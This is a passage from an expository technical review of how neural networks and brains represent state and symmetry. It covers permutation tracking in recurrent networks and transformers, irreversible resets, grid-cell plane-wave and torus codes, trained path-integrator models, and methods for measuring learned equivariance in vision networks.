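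S_5 marks the limit of this approach. Grazzi and colleagues cite proofs by Merrill and others that no transformer or diagonal linear recurrent network of fixed depth can track S_5 over sequences of arbitrary length, even if its numerical precision grows logarithmically with length. The proofs assume that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a standard conjecture about what circuits of fixed depth can compute. A transformer with enough layers for the tree can still track S_5 up to some maximum length.

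The limit applies to many practical problems besides shuffled cups, including following a chess game and evaluating code, because they are at least as hard as tracking permutations in S_5. DeltaProduct avoids the limit because each step multiplies by a matrix that need not commute with the previous ones, and the number of sequential steps grows with the sequence's length.

### Language models that track permutations

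*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies the same kind of problem in transformers. The researchers trained or fine-tuned language models to predict the final position of each object after a series of rearrangements, then analyzed the models' internal computations. They describe several algorithms that a transformer could use and identify two that the models learned.

One algorithm, the associative algorithm, combines moves into products over longer and longer stretches, similar to the construction by Liu and colleagues. The other, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes whether the overall permutation is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible final states. It then uses an associative scan to determine which of the remaining states is correct.

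Parity is the sign irrep, so the second algorithm uses one nontrivial irrep. This fits the order of learning that Marchetti and colleagues derive for two-layer networks, which learn the sign first when inputs are one-hot, but their theorem does not cover transformers. The algorithm is also compatible with the transformer's near-zero score for parity in the table above, because Grazzi and colleagues tested networks on sequences longer than those in training, and a parity heuristic can be useful even if it works only up to the training length.

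Finding an associative scan in a network is evidence for a tree-shaped computation, but not for the larger irreps at its nodes. The scan specifies which products the network computes and in what order, but not how it stores a permutation or multiplies two of them. The network could use matrices of the standard irrep, comparisons of cosets, or a memorized table of products. To test for irreps, one could measure how much of the activations for intermediate products lies in each isotypic subspace, then replace the part in the standard irrep with that of another permutation and check whether the predicted positions change accordingly.

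### Resets and other irreversible moves

All the moves so far can be undone, but many changes of state can't. Switching a light off leaves it off whether it was on or off before, and assigning a new value to a program variable erases the old one. Moves of this kind form a semigroup, a set of transformations that can be composed but may lack inverses.

Matrices can also represent semigroup actions, but the matrix of a reset is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Suppose a light is off in state (1, 0) and on in state (0, 1). Switching it off sends (x, y) to (x + y, 0), and switching it on sends (x, y) to (0, x + y). Both moves send (1, −1), the difference between the two states, to zero.

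The line through (1, −1) is therefore a preserved subspace. If the moves formed a group, Maschke's theorem would guarantee a second preserved line, and the two lines would span the plane. Here there is no second line, because one move sends every vector outside the first line to a nonzero multiple of (1, 0) and the other sends it to a nonzero multiple of (0, 1). Semigroup representations may not split into irreps because the averaging step in the theorem's proof needs inverses, which resets do not have.

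In a linear recurrent layer, the part of the representation that doesn't split off is exactly what the vector B contributes. Let d be the difference x − y, which is 1 when the light is off and −1 when it is on. A flip multiplies d by −1, as in the sign irrep. A reset multiplies d by 0 and then adds 1 or −1. In the group case, we could remove B by measuring the state from its average, but a reset needs B to add the 1 or −1.

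The link between symmetry and geometry is also weaker for semigroup actions. Elements of a symmetry group leave all similarities unchanged. If a reset that sends every item to r did the same, the similarity of any two items would equal that of r with itself, leaving no geometric structure to explain.

Groups are still part of the description, because a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks down any finite automaton into a cascade of simpler ones whose moves are either permutations or resets. Grazzi and colleagues use this theorem to prove that linear recurrent networks with enough reflections per step can simulate every finite automaton. Each layer handles one automaton of the cascade, using permutation matrices for the permutations and a zero matrix with a suitable input term B for the resets. The number of layers can grow exponentially with the number of states in the worst case, so the proof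 shows what these networks can compute but doesn't describe what they learn.

The matrices that handle reflections well need many steps to reset the state. Each DeltaNet step can delete only one direction of the state, so clearing a head with 128 dimensions takes 128 inputs. DeltaProduct, with three steps per input, needs about 43. A forget gate can clear the state at once by multiplying all of it by a single number. Siems and colleagues found that a language model with two steps per input still performed better with such a gate.

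Marchetti and colleagues leave irreversible moves for future work, so their theorems on which features a network learns, and in what order, apply to shuffling the cups but not to returning them all to their starting places in a single move.

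## Grid cells and the representation of movement in space

An animal walking in the dark can track its position by adding up its movements, an ability called path integration. This is state tracking with continuous moves, where the state is a position and each move is a displacement with a length and a direction. Walking back undoes any displacement, and two displacements lead to the same place in either order, so displacements form a commutative group.

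Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. In 2005, Hafting and colleagues found that each of these cells fires at many places in a room and that these places form a hexagonal lattice, in which each place has six equally distant neighbours. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the attempts to explain this pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted but not rotated from cell to cell. A rodent has a handful of modules with different lattices. Other cells, called conjunctive cells, fire on such a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

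There is strong evidence that grid cells support path integration. For example, removing a type of glutamate receptor from the part of the brain that contains grid cells disrupted those cells in mice but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

Dorrell and Whittington also explain why shifted copies of one lattice are useful. If a cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is always the one whose lattice is shifted one step north, whichever firing field the animal was in. If the fields were scattered irregularly, each place would need a different rule for which cell fires next.

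### From displacements to plane waves

Let g(x) be the list of firing rates at position x. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, require every displacement Δ to have a matrix M(Δ) that updates the firing rates correctly wherever the animal is:

g(x + Δ) = M(Δ)g(x).

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, use the same equation in the linear version of their model. On the space that the firing rates span, M(Δ₁ + Δ₂) must equal M(Δ₁)M(Δ₂), so the matrices form a representation of the translations of the plane. Because translations commute, the matrices also commute.

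The next step uses the fact that firing rates are bounded. Each matrix turns one possible list of firing rates into another, so the matrices are also bounded. If one of them stretched some direction, repeating the displacement would make the firing rates grow without limit. If it shrank some direction, walking the other way would do the same. All eigenvalues therefore have size 1, and one can diagonalize all the matrices together. Along each shared eigenvector, M(Δ) multiplies by a single number m(Δ), and these numbers satisfy m(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = m(Δ₁)m(Δ₂). The only continuous solutions of size 1 are

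m(Δ) = e^(ik·Δ),

where the wave vector k points in the direction along which the wave varies and has length 2π divided by the wavelength.

These are the irreps of the translation group. They correspond to the twelve frequencies of the months, except that k can be any vector in the plane. Because firing rates are real, k and −k occur together, and the firing rate of neuron n is a constant plus a sum of plane waves:

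g_n(x) = a_n + Σ_d [b_nd cos(k_d·x) + c_nd sin(k_d·x)].

All neurons share the same wave vectors. With N neurons, there must be fewer than N/2 wave vectors, because each one takes up two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, and the constant term takes up another.

Without the bound on firing rates, other solutions exist. Three neurons could store the two coordinates of the position and the number 1, and a matrix could add each displacement to the coordinates. These matrices commute and compose correctly, but they aren't diagonalizable. Maschke's theorem rules out such cases for finite groups, but the group of translations is infinite. Dorrell and colleagues avoid these cases by treating the room as a small patch of a very large torus. They point out that a neuron storing a coordinate would need negative or unlimited firing rates anyway.

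### Three waves and a torus

Suppose a module uses three waves of equal wavelength whose directions are 60 degrees apart, and that one cell adds them up:

f(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x).

The middle wave vector is the sum of the other two, k₂ = k₁ + k₃, so a crest of the second wave passes through every point where crests of the first and third cross. At these points, f reaches its maximum of 3. The points form a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of about 1.15 wavelengths, so waves 26 cm long produce firing fields 30 cm apart. Because f never drops below −1.5, adding 1.5 makes the firing rate non-negative.

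The other cells in the module have the same pattern shifted to other positions. A shift changes the phases of the waves but not their wave vectors, so apart from the constant term, the activity of the whole module lies in a six-dimensional space.

The activity depends on position only through the two angles k₁·x and k₃·x, because their sum gives the phase of the middle wave. It therefore lies on a torus, as in networks that add numbers using two frequencies. When the animal walks from one firing field of a cell to the next, the module's activity travels around the torus and returns to where it started. The torus is the orbit of a single activity vector under translations. The vector's stabilizer consists of the displacements between lattice points, and each point on the torus corresponds to one coset of the stabilizer. A module therefore can't distinguish positions one lattice step apart,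 but several modules with different spacings can.

Representation theory gives the plane waves but doesn't determine which ones a module uses. A single wave produces stripes, and two perpendicular waves produce a square lattice, for which the module's activity also lies on a torus.

Even deriving the torus requires an assumption beyond group structure and bounded firing rates. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) derives it from these two properties using a theorem about compact groups, but compactness also requires the set of activity vectors to be closed. Three waves with unrelated wave vectors produce bounded activity that never exactly repeats and comes arbitrarily close to every point of a three-dimensional torus. A two-dimensional torus requires a relation between the wave vectors, such as k₂ = k₁ + k₃.

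### Conditions that favour hexagons

Gao and colleagues add a condition they call isotropic scaling, which requires the activity to change at the same rate in every direction the animal moves. They justify it by how noise affects the decoded position. If each neuron has noise of variance τ² and the activity changes by s per unit of distance, the expected squared error in the decoded position is 2τ²/s². Because the rate is the same in every direction, noise causes no more error in one direction than in another.

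Gao and colleagues prove that three equal waves 60 degrees apart satisfy isotropic scaling. The squared rate of change is proportional to the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the movement and the waves, which is 3/2 for every direction. But two equal perpendicular waves also satisfy it, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Isotropic scaling by itself therefore isn't enough to produce a hexagonal pattern, and Gao and colleagues leave the proof that it leads to one for future work.

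Xu and colleagues use the same condition under the name conformal isometry. They also have no proof, and their analysis allows both square and hexagonal lattices. But their training method may favour hexagons because it compares steps of small but finite length. For a step of about a sixth of a wavelength, the change in activity varies with direction by about 2 percent in the square code and about 0.02 percent in the hexagonal one.

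Both groups found hexagonal firing patterns in simulations. Gao and colleagues trained 192 model neurons, divided in advance into 16 modules, to update their activity with matrices and to reproduce the activity of place cells, hippocampal neurons that typically fire at one location. About 73 percent of the model neurons passed a standard test for hexagonal firing. The hexagonal patterns disappeared when the researchers removed the isotropic scaling term from the training objective, but not when they removed other assumptions, such as non-negative connections to the place cells.

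Xu and colleagues replaced the matrices with a recurrent ReLU network and again found hexagonal patterns. The derivation of plane waves above doesn't apply directly, because the network's updates are not linear. Once the activity lies on a torus, each neuron's firing rate is still a sum of waves that fit the lattice, though possibly an infinite one.

Dorrell and colleagues use conditions based more directly on what neurons can do and what the code is for. Firing rates must be non-negative, each neuron's mean squared firing rate is fixed, and activity should differ as much as possible between positions the animal needs to tell apart.

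Firing rates cannot be negative, so a wave needs a constant added to it, which uses up part of the allowed firing without carrying information about position. For a single wave, 33 percent of the mean squared firing rate varies with position. The share falls to 20 percent for two perpendicular waves but rises to 40 percent for three waves 60 degrees apart, because the troughs of the three waves never coincide. Adding more waves from the same lattice raises the share further. Since the number of wave vectors is limited, the neurons have to use the same ones, which makes their firing patterns shifted copies of one another.

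With enough waves, however, all lattices do equally well by this measure. The range of useful wavelengths then favours hexagons. Waves much longer than the area the animal visits hardly vary within it, and very short ones separate positions that are too close together to matter. The useful wave vectors therefore lie in a ring, and a hexagonal lattice fits more of them into the ring than any other lattice.

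The same objective also produces several modules. Waves whose frequencies have a simple ratio, such as 3 to 2, often repeat at the same positions, so together they distinguish fewer positions than unrelated waves would. But each neuron needs waves with simple ratios to keep its firing rate non-negative. Having several modules resolves this conflict, because the waves can be related within each module and unrelated between modules. In a simulation with 64 neurons, three modules emerged without being built in.

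| | Gao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Dorrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Matrices | Recurrent ReLU network | Matrices |
| Added condition | Equal rate of change in all directions | The same | Non-negative, bounded firing and separated positions |
| Place cells in the objective | Yes | Yes | No |
| Modules | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | Emerge |
| Support for hexagons | Simulation and a proof that they satisfy the condition | Simulation | Simulation and a partly heuristic argument |

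Dorrell and Whittington conclude that all these ingredients are needed. Models optimized only to encode position efficiently often produce place cells. Some produce hexagonal firing, but their cells don't form modules with a common orientation. In one type, the orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which experimenters do not observe. Sharing an orientation makes cells slightly worse at encoding position, so the shared orientation of real grid cells is evidence that the code must also support movement.

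### The torus in recorded activity

Testing whether a module's activity lies on a torus requires recording many of its cells at once. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in and near the medial entorhinal cortex of three rats. They identified six modules and analyzed the 65 to 149 grid cells in each whose firing did not depend on head direction.

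Gardner et al. (2022) first reduced the activity of each grid cell module to six principal components, which explained a particularly large share of the variance. Three plane waves would also need six dimensions. They then used persistent cohomology, a method that gradually enlarges a ball around each data point and records which holes last longest. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed these four features as the rats foraged in an open box, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

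A square lattice would also produce a torus, so the two loops alone are not evidence that the lattice is hexagonal. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the loops to assign coordinates to the torus and found that the two coordinate directions crossed at 60 degrees, as a hexagonal lattice requires.

The torus persisted when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the firing patterns of individual cells were less regular. Each cell's preferred position on the torus moved by about 32 degrees between the box and the track, compared with 136 degrees in shuffled data. The torus was present in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one module where it seemed absent during slow-wave sleep, it still appeared in a subset of 69 cells that fire in bursts.

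These findings suggest that connections within the network maintain the torus, because a sleeping rat receives no information about its position from the room. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) adds to this evidence by finding the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, a one-dimensional task. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) report in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear in such data.

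The recordings support a periodic code but do not test the linear equation that produces plane waves, since a recurrent network could move its activity around the same torus by a nonlinear rule. A test of the equation could fit a matrix to each displacement in one part of the box, then check whether that matrix predicts the change in activity for the same displacement elsewhere in the box.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

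Grid cells have also been central to a dispute about what we can learn about the brain from trained networks. Cueva and Wei reported in 2018 that recurrent networks trained to path integrate developed grid-like units. Banino and colleagues separately reported this the same year, and Sorscher and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019. If such units appeared whenever a network learned to path integrate, the task alone would explain grid cells well.

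Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training settings and output formats. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate the current position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit that scored highly on a test for grid-like firing.

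The output format made the largest difference. Grids did not appear when the network had to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or the activity of place cells with Gaussian firing fields. They appeared when the target place cells had firing fields with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, which real place cells do not have.

If all the target cells have the same firing field at different positions, the similarity between two positions depends only on the displacement between them, so the eigenvectors are plane waves by the symmetry argument for similarity matrices. The field's shape matters because it determines the eigenvalues. A Gaussian field gives the largest eigenvalue to the constant wave, which has no spatial pattern. Adding a suitable surround cancels the constant wave and gives the largest eigenvalues to waves of a single wavelength in all directions. If firing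 must be non-negative, these waves can combine into a hexagonal pattern.

Whether the constant wave dominates can depend on small details of the surround. Sorscher and colleagues' paper described the field as the difference between two Gaussians of equal height, but the code first scaled each one to sum to 1. Without that scaling, the wider Gaussian has the larger sum, so the constant wave dominates again. Networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained with the published formula did not develop grids.

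They also varied the heights of the two Gaussians within the range where Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 runs matched the networks trained with the scaled version, and two runs that differed from it only in random seed did not. When grids appeared, almost every network had a single module, and the width of the target fields determined the module's spacing. Giving the target cells several fields of different sizes, as real place cells have, removed the grids without making the networks worse at path integration.

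Sorscher and colleagues replied later in 2022, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues defended the original criticism in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). In their review of the exchange, Dorrell and Whittington see the unrealistic place cells as the more serious problem. They do not consider sensitivity to parameters fatal, since the brain could use parameters that work. The run counts support this reading, because a low success rate across settings chosen by researchers shows that path integration alone doesn't require grid cells, but doesn't measure how likely evolution was to produce them.

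Path integration still affects the grids in these models. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models with the same target place cells produce grids with a common orientation only if they must also path integrate. Gao and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids with Gaussian place cells by adding isotropic scaling, so the inhibitory surround is not the only way to select the waves that produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves suggest combining path integration with non-negative firing, high coding capacity and resistance to errors, and describe Dorrell and colleagues' work as promising.

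### Distorted rooms and moves that do not commute

If the same matrix represents a given displacement everywhere, the lattice must be perfectly regular. Real lattices bend in trapezoidal rooms, and Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't currently predict this. Gardner and colleagues' results suggest that the distortion arises in the mapping from the room to the torus. In that case the matrices could stay the same, but a step near a slanted wall would count as a slightly different displacement from the same step elsewhere.

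The theory predicts that the best waves fit a whole number of wavelengths between the walls of a room. If one side shrinks to two thirds of its length, a wave that fitted three times along it now fits exactly twice and can remain unchanged, while others must adjust. Dorrell and colleagues found this pattern in earlier recordings of the same cells in a square and a rectangular room, but these comparisons are preliminary.

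Displacements also commute in three dimensions, so the same argument predicts a regular three-dimensional lattice. Recordings published in 2021 instead showed irregular firing fields in climbing rats and only local order in flying bats. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that the animals navigate suboptimally in three dimensions. Alternatively, the cells may not encode all three dimensions equally. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), a theory of grid-cell activity, cites a 2026 preprint from Yartsev's group on a two-dimensional grid code in freely flying bats.

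Whether moves commute also depends on how the animal measures them. "One metre north" and "one metre east" commute, but "turn left" and "step forward" do not. Suppose a finite set of neurons represented each turn and each forward step with a matrix. Turning, stepping and turning back is the same as stepping in another direction, so every turn would have to map the set of wave vectors to itself. A hexagonal set is unchanged by turns of 60 degrees but not by smaller ones, and no finite set of nonzero vectors is unchanged by every turn. A finite, bounded code of this linear kind therefore can't track position from turns and forward steps alone.

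Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the matrix for a step depend on the animal's heading, which head-direction cells could supply. The grid code then only has to handle displacements relative to the room. Some grid cells, called conjunctive cells, are also tuned to head direction. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also describes a three-dimensional torus for groups of these cells.

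## Equivariance that vision networks learn without being built for it

The grid-cell models start from the requirement that every displacement has its own matrix. Image classifiers usually learn from photographs and labels without any such requirement. Their features can still change in a regular way when someone shifts, rotates or mirrors the picture. If φ(x) is the list of features that a layer computes from an image x, the layer is equivariant under a transformation g when a single map M_g works for every image:

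φ(gx) = M_g φ(x).

If the maps are linear and the equation holds exactly, the maps form a representation on the space that the features span, as in the grid-cell models.

An architecture can have some equivariance built in. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image shifts its features, except near the borders or when the shift isn't a whole number of pixels. It has no such built-in equivariance to rotations or mirror images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn how they relate, so it has even less symmetry built in.

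### Eight edge detectors

Consider eight units that look at the same spot in an image. Each detects an edge between a dark and a light side, and their preferred directions are 45 degrees apart. If a unit's response depends only on the angle between the edge and its preferred direction, an edge at 0 degrees might produce the responses

(4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

Rotating the image by 45 degrees about that spot moves each response to the next unit, giving (1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A rotation by 45m degrees moves the responses m places, so the eight units carry the regular representation of Z_8.

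A Fourier transform across the units separates the irreps. For the first list, the coefficient at frequency k is 4 + 2cos(45°·k). Rotating the image changes the coefficient's phase but not its size.

| Frequency | Size of coefficient | Effect of rotating the image by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | None |
| 1 and 7 | 5.41 | Rotates a plane by 45° |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | Rotates a plane by 90° |
| 3 and 5 | 2.59 | Rotates a plane by 135° |
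| 4 | 2 | Reverses the sign |

The total activity stays the same, the first plane gives the direction of the edge, and the remaining coefficients describe the shape of the response.

A smoother response uses fewer irreps. If each unit responded with 1 plus the cosine of the angle, only frequencies 0, 1 and 7 would remain, and the eight units' activity would lie in three dimensions. Finding eight rotated units therefore doesn't show which irreps their activity occupies. Even finding all the irreps isn't evidence that training selected them, because any complete family of rotated copies carries the regular representation. In the example, each unit contains every frequency, whereas most neurons in the modular addition networks specialize in one.

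Unlike an edge, a line looks the same after half a turn. A line detector therefore has only four distinct copies under Z_8, one for each coset of {0, 4}, and the odd frequencies disappear.

### Rotated and mirrored families

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, contain families of detectors that are rotated copies of one another. These families detect curves, lines and boundaries between fine and coarse texture. One family has ten curve detectors, which they describe with the group Z_10. One can check that the units are copies by rotating images that activate one of them and seeing whether the others fire in turn.

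In the middle layers, rotated copies of the same detector become less common and horizontally mirrored pairs become more common. For example, one detector responds to dog snouts that point left and another to snouts that point right. This fits the training data, where dogs face either way but are rarely upside down.

Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and orientation. Shifting both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps them, and so does rotating the detector by 180 degrees. Doing both leaves the detector unchanged, so the combined transformation belongs to its stabilizer.

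Many families fit the group description only loosely. Some are missing copies. Copies at different scales are usually in different layers, so enlarging the image can't simply permute the units of one layer. Olah and colleagues also count long-snouted and short-snouted versions of a dog detector as equivariant, although no simple transformation of the image relates them.

The weights between families provide further evidence. Earlier curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of these weights rotates with the later detector. The connection therefore depends on the relative orientation of the two units. Where this holds, the weight matrix commutes with the group, so a Fourier transform splits the connections into a separate part for each irrep. Olah and colleagues point out that networks with built-in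 symmetry impose the same constraint on their weights.

They chose their clearest examples, so the examples show that such circuits exist but not how common they are. As a check, they trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. It classified images very poorly, but it learned similar families of curve, boundary and fur detectors.

### Measuring equivariance

To measure equivariance without inspecting units by hand, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fitted the map M_g to data. They looked for a matrix A and a vector b that minimize

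(1/n) Σ ℓ(φ(gx_i), Aφ(x_i) + b) + λR(A),

where ℓ measures the prediction error over n images and R(A) restricts the map, for example by predicting each feature from only a few nearby ones. The restriction is important because a layer that loses no information always has some map from old features to new ones. Only a simple map that works for all images is informative.

For the convolutional network AlexNet, they also chose maps that helped the later layers classify transformed images correctly. The table gives the resulting error rates on ImageNet. AlexNet's error rate on unchanged images is 43 percent.

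| Layer with the fitted map | Left–right mirror | Upside-down flip | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 75 | 75 |
| First convolutional layer | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Third | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Fifth | 44 | 51 | 53 |

A linear map applied to AlexNet's first-layer features compensated almost completely for a flip or rotation that the network had not learned to handle. In the fifth layer, such a map still recovered most of the lost classification performance. From the third layer on, these maps gave better classification than maps fitted to reproduce the features, but they reproduced the features less accurately. The results for the deeper layers therefore apply mainly to the information that later layers use.

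Mirroring needs no map because the network is nearly invariant to it. In the fifth layer, 99.6 percent of the channels (the separate feature types) were approximately invariant to mirroring, compared with 18 percent for upside-down flips and 22 percent for rotations. This reveals a weakness of the method, since an invariant layer gets a perfect score with the identity as its map, even if its output is constant.

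*Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) corrects for this by dividing the error by the amount that the features change:

average of |φ(x) − M'φ(gx)| / |φ(x) − φ(gx)|,

where M' maps the transformed features back. The identity map now scores 1 instead of 0. For an exactly invariant layer, the ratio is 0/0 and has no value.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting a map by specifying it in advance. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t, and let ρ(g_t) be the change that it should produce in the output. The Lie derivative is

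Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

If a network is equivariant, transforming the input by t and then undoing the transformation in the output gives the same result for every t, so the derivative Lf is zero. The local equivariance error is the average of |Lf(x)|² over the images, divided by the number of outputs. The chain rule splits Lf into contributions from the individual layers, so we can find which layers break equivariance.

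The method depends on ρ. For class scores, ρ is the identity, so the error measures only invariance. For intermediate features, Gruver and colleagues rotate the grid of positions but leave the channels in place. The eight edge detectors would fail this test because rotating the image also permutes their channels.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows the problem on networks with exact rotation symmetry built in. On point clouds, a normalized version of the local error was 1.00 for the exactly equivariant network and 0.25 for an untrained one, whose features barely changed with the input.

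Their alternative uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs neither a fitted nor an assumed map. It compares the similarities among a set of images before and after rotating all of them. If K and K' are the two matrices of inner products, with the average features subtracted, then

CKA = ⟨K, K'⟩ / (‖K‖·‖K'‖),

where ⟨K, K'⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. If M_g is an orthogonal matrix, so that it preserves lengths and angles, then K = K' and the score is 1. This is the condition M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) from the theory of similarity matrices. An invariant layer also scores 1, and a score below 1 may only mean that the map is not orthogonal.

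*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* takes a middle course between fitting a map and assuming one. In it, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) transform the image, then search the original features for the channel whose transformed map correlates best with each new one:

score for channel c = max over c' of corr(φ_c(gx), gφ_c'(x)).

This test allows rotation to permute channels but not to mix them. It can also miss a permutation if its angles don't match the spacing of the detectors. It uses rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, but in a family of ten detectors spaced exactly 36 degrees apart, a 90-degree rotation falls halfway between two units.

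The simplest measure uses only the network's predictions. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) count how many rotated versions of an image get the same predicted class as the original. This measures output consistency, not how the features change, and a network that assigns every image to the same class would be perfectly consistent.

### Aliasing

Even a convolutional network is not exactly equivariant to shifts, because it stores its features on a grid of limited resolution. A row of eight samples can represent waves only up to frequency 4. A wave of frequency 5 has the same values at the eight sample points as a wave of frequency −3, so the two are identical in the layer's features, an effect called aliasing.

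Shifting an image by a fraction b of its width multiplies a wave of frequency n by e^(−2πinb), which is an irrep of the group of shifts. Aliasing replaces one irrep with another. When the image moves right, the wave of frequency 5 should also move right, but the stored wave moves left. If the shift is a whole number of pixels, the two irreps give the same factor, so tests that use whole-pixel shifts can't detect aliasing in the layer they are applied to.

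Gruver and colleagues prove that for shifts along a row, aliasing contributes an error proportional to

Σ H_n² · (Alias(n) − n)²,

where H_n is the strength of frequency n and Alias(n) is the frequency that the grid stores instead. In the example, the last factor is (−3 − 5)² = 64.

Two common operations cause aliasing. Downsampling reduces the number of samples, which lowers the highest frequency the grid can hold. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU create sharp corners, which contain high frequencies. Gruver and colleagues split the error by layer and found that these two operations accounted for much of it in convolutional networks. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which turns the image into patches. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the split by layer was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which supports aliasing as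 a shared cause.

CKA does not detect this loss, so a high CKA score doesn't rule out aliasing. In a test by Schlesinger and colleagues, simple subsampling raised the ordinary equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, and blurring the features before subsampling reduced it to 0.153.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Gruver and colleagues applied their measure to 410 trained classifiers. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors under shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers or Mixers, which process patches with ordinary fully connected layers.

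Bruintjes and colleagues got a different result for the intermediate layers. They compared four convolutional networks with one vision transformer and one Mixer on 2,000 ImageNet images. The convolutional networks scored higher for both shifts and rotations in the early and middle layers. But after the features were averaged over all positions, the transformer had the highest rotation score of the six.

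These results are compatible because Gruver and colleagues compared final outputs. A network can give the same answer for a rotated image without transforming its intermediate features in a simple way. Conversely, the two models with the most rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, had the least at the end. With only six models, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to infer how features behave from consistent answers.

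The networks also learned different kinds of symmetry for different transformations. For shifts, each channel was its own best match, so the networks did not use separate channels for different positions. For rotations, the early layers had more equivariance than invariance, as one would expect if they contained families of rotated features like those in InceptionV1.

### Training data, augmentation and size

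Bruintjes and colleagues tested whether the task causes rotation equivariance by training a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten digit dataset. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, which look similar to rotated digits. In the first version, the digits were upright. In the second, they were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and the network only had to identify the digit. In the third, it had to identify both the digit and its rotation.

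Rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers was about the same in all three, and differences appeared only near the output. Upright digits were therefore enough to produce equivariance in those layers. This may be because strokes and edges occur at many angles even in upright images, so the local symmetry can be present even when the task has no symmetry.

Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) can affect deeper layers of the network. In experiments on small photographs, random crops and a mixture of random distortions increased shift equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Horizontal flips had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, slightly reduced shift equivariance in the middle layers.

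Schlesinger and colleagues compared networks trained with and without rotation augmentation on image recognition, colouring, fluid flow and mechanical stress, using ten random seeds for each combination. Augmentation raised the CKA of the final layer on most tasks, but not on colouring, which they suggest depends more on texture than on position. In a separate test on point clouds, the distance from a perfect CKA score was 0.460 for an untrained network, 0.042 after ordinary training and 0.009 after training with augmentation.

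The effect of network size on equivariance depends on where in the network one measures it. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models, larger training sets and better training methods all reduced the equivariance error of the output, even when the training methods had no obvious connection to shifts. These changes had more effect than BlurPool, a filter designed to reduce aliasing. Bruintjes and colleagues varied the number of channels in one architecture and found that wider networks had less shift equivariance in their intermediate layers, although the final invariance was the same. They interpret this as a sign that small networks learn equivariant features to save capacity.

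### Tests on current vision models

Recent tests of large pretrained models mostly measure how much features change when an image is transformed, which is narrower than testing whether the features follow a group action. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features of an image with those of its rotated copies in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and Stable Diffusion. The similarity between them falls as the angle grows in all five models, most steeply in DINOv2.

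This rules out invariance but not equivariance, because similarity also falls at first on an exact orbit of an orthogonal representation. There, the similarity between an image and its copy rotated by θ is Σ w_k cos(kθ), where w_k is the strength of frequency k. A better test for an orbit is whether the copies at 30 and 60 degrees are as similar as those at 0 and 30.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tests whether a simple classifier that labels each part of an image from DINOv2's features still works when the image is transformed. The paper computes the transformed image's features, moves them back to their original positions and applies the unchanged classifier. The overlap with the correct labels is 0.762 for untransformed images and 0.760 after a shift that wraps around the edges. It drops to 0.476 after an upside-down flip and 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation.

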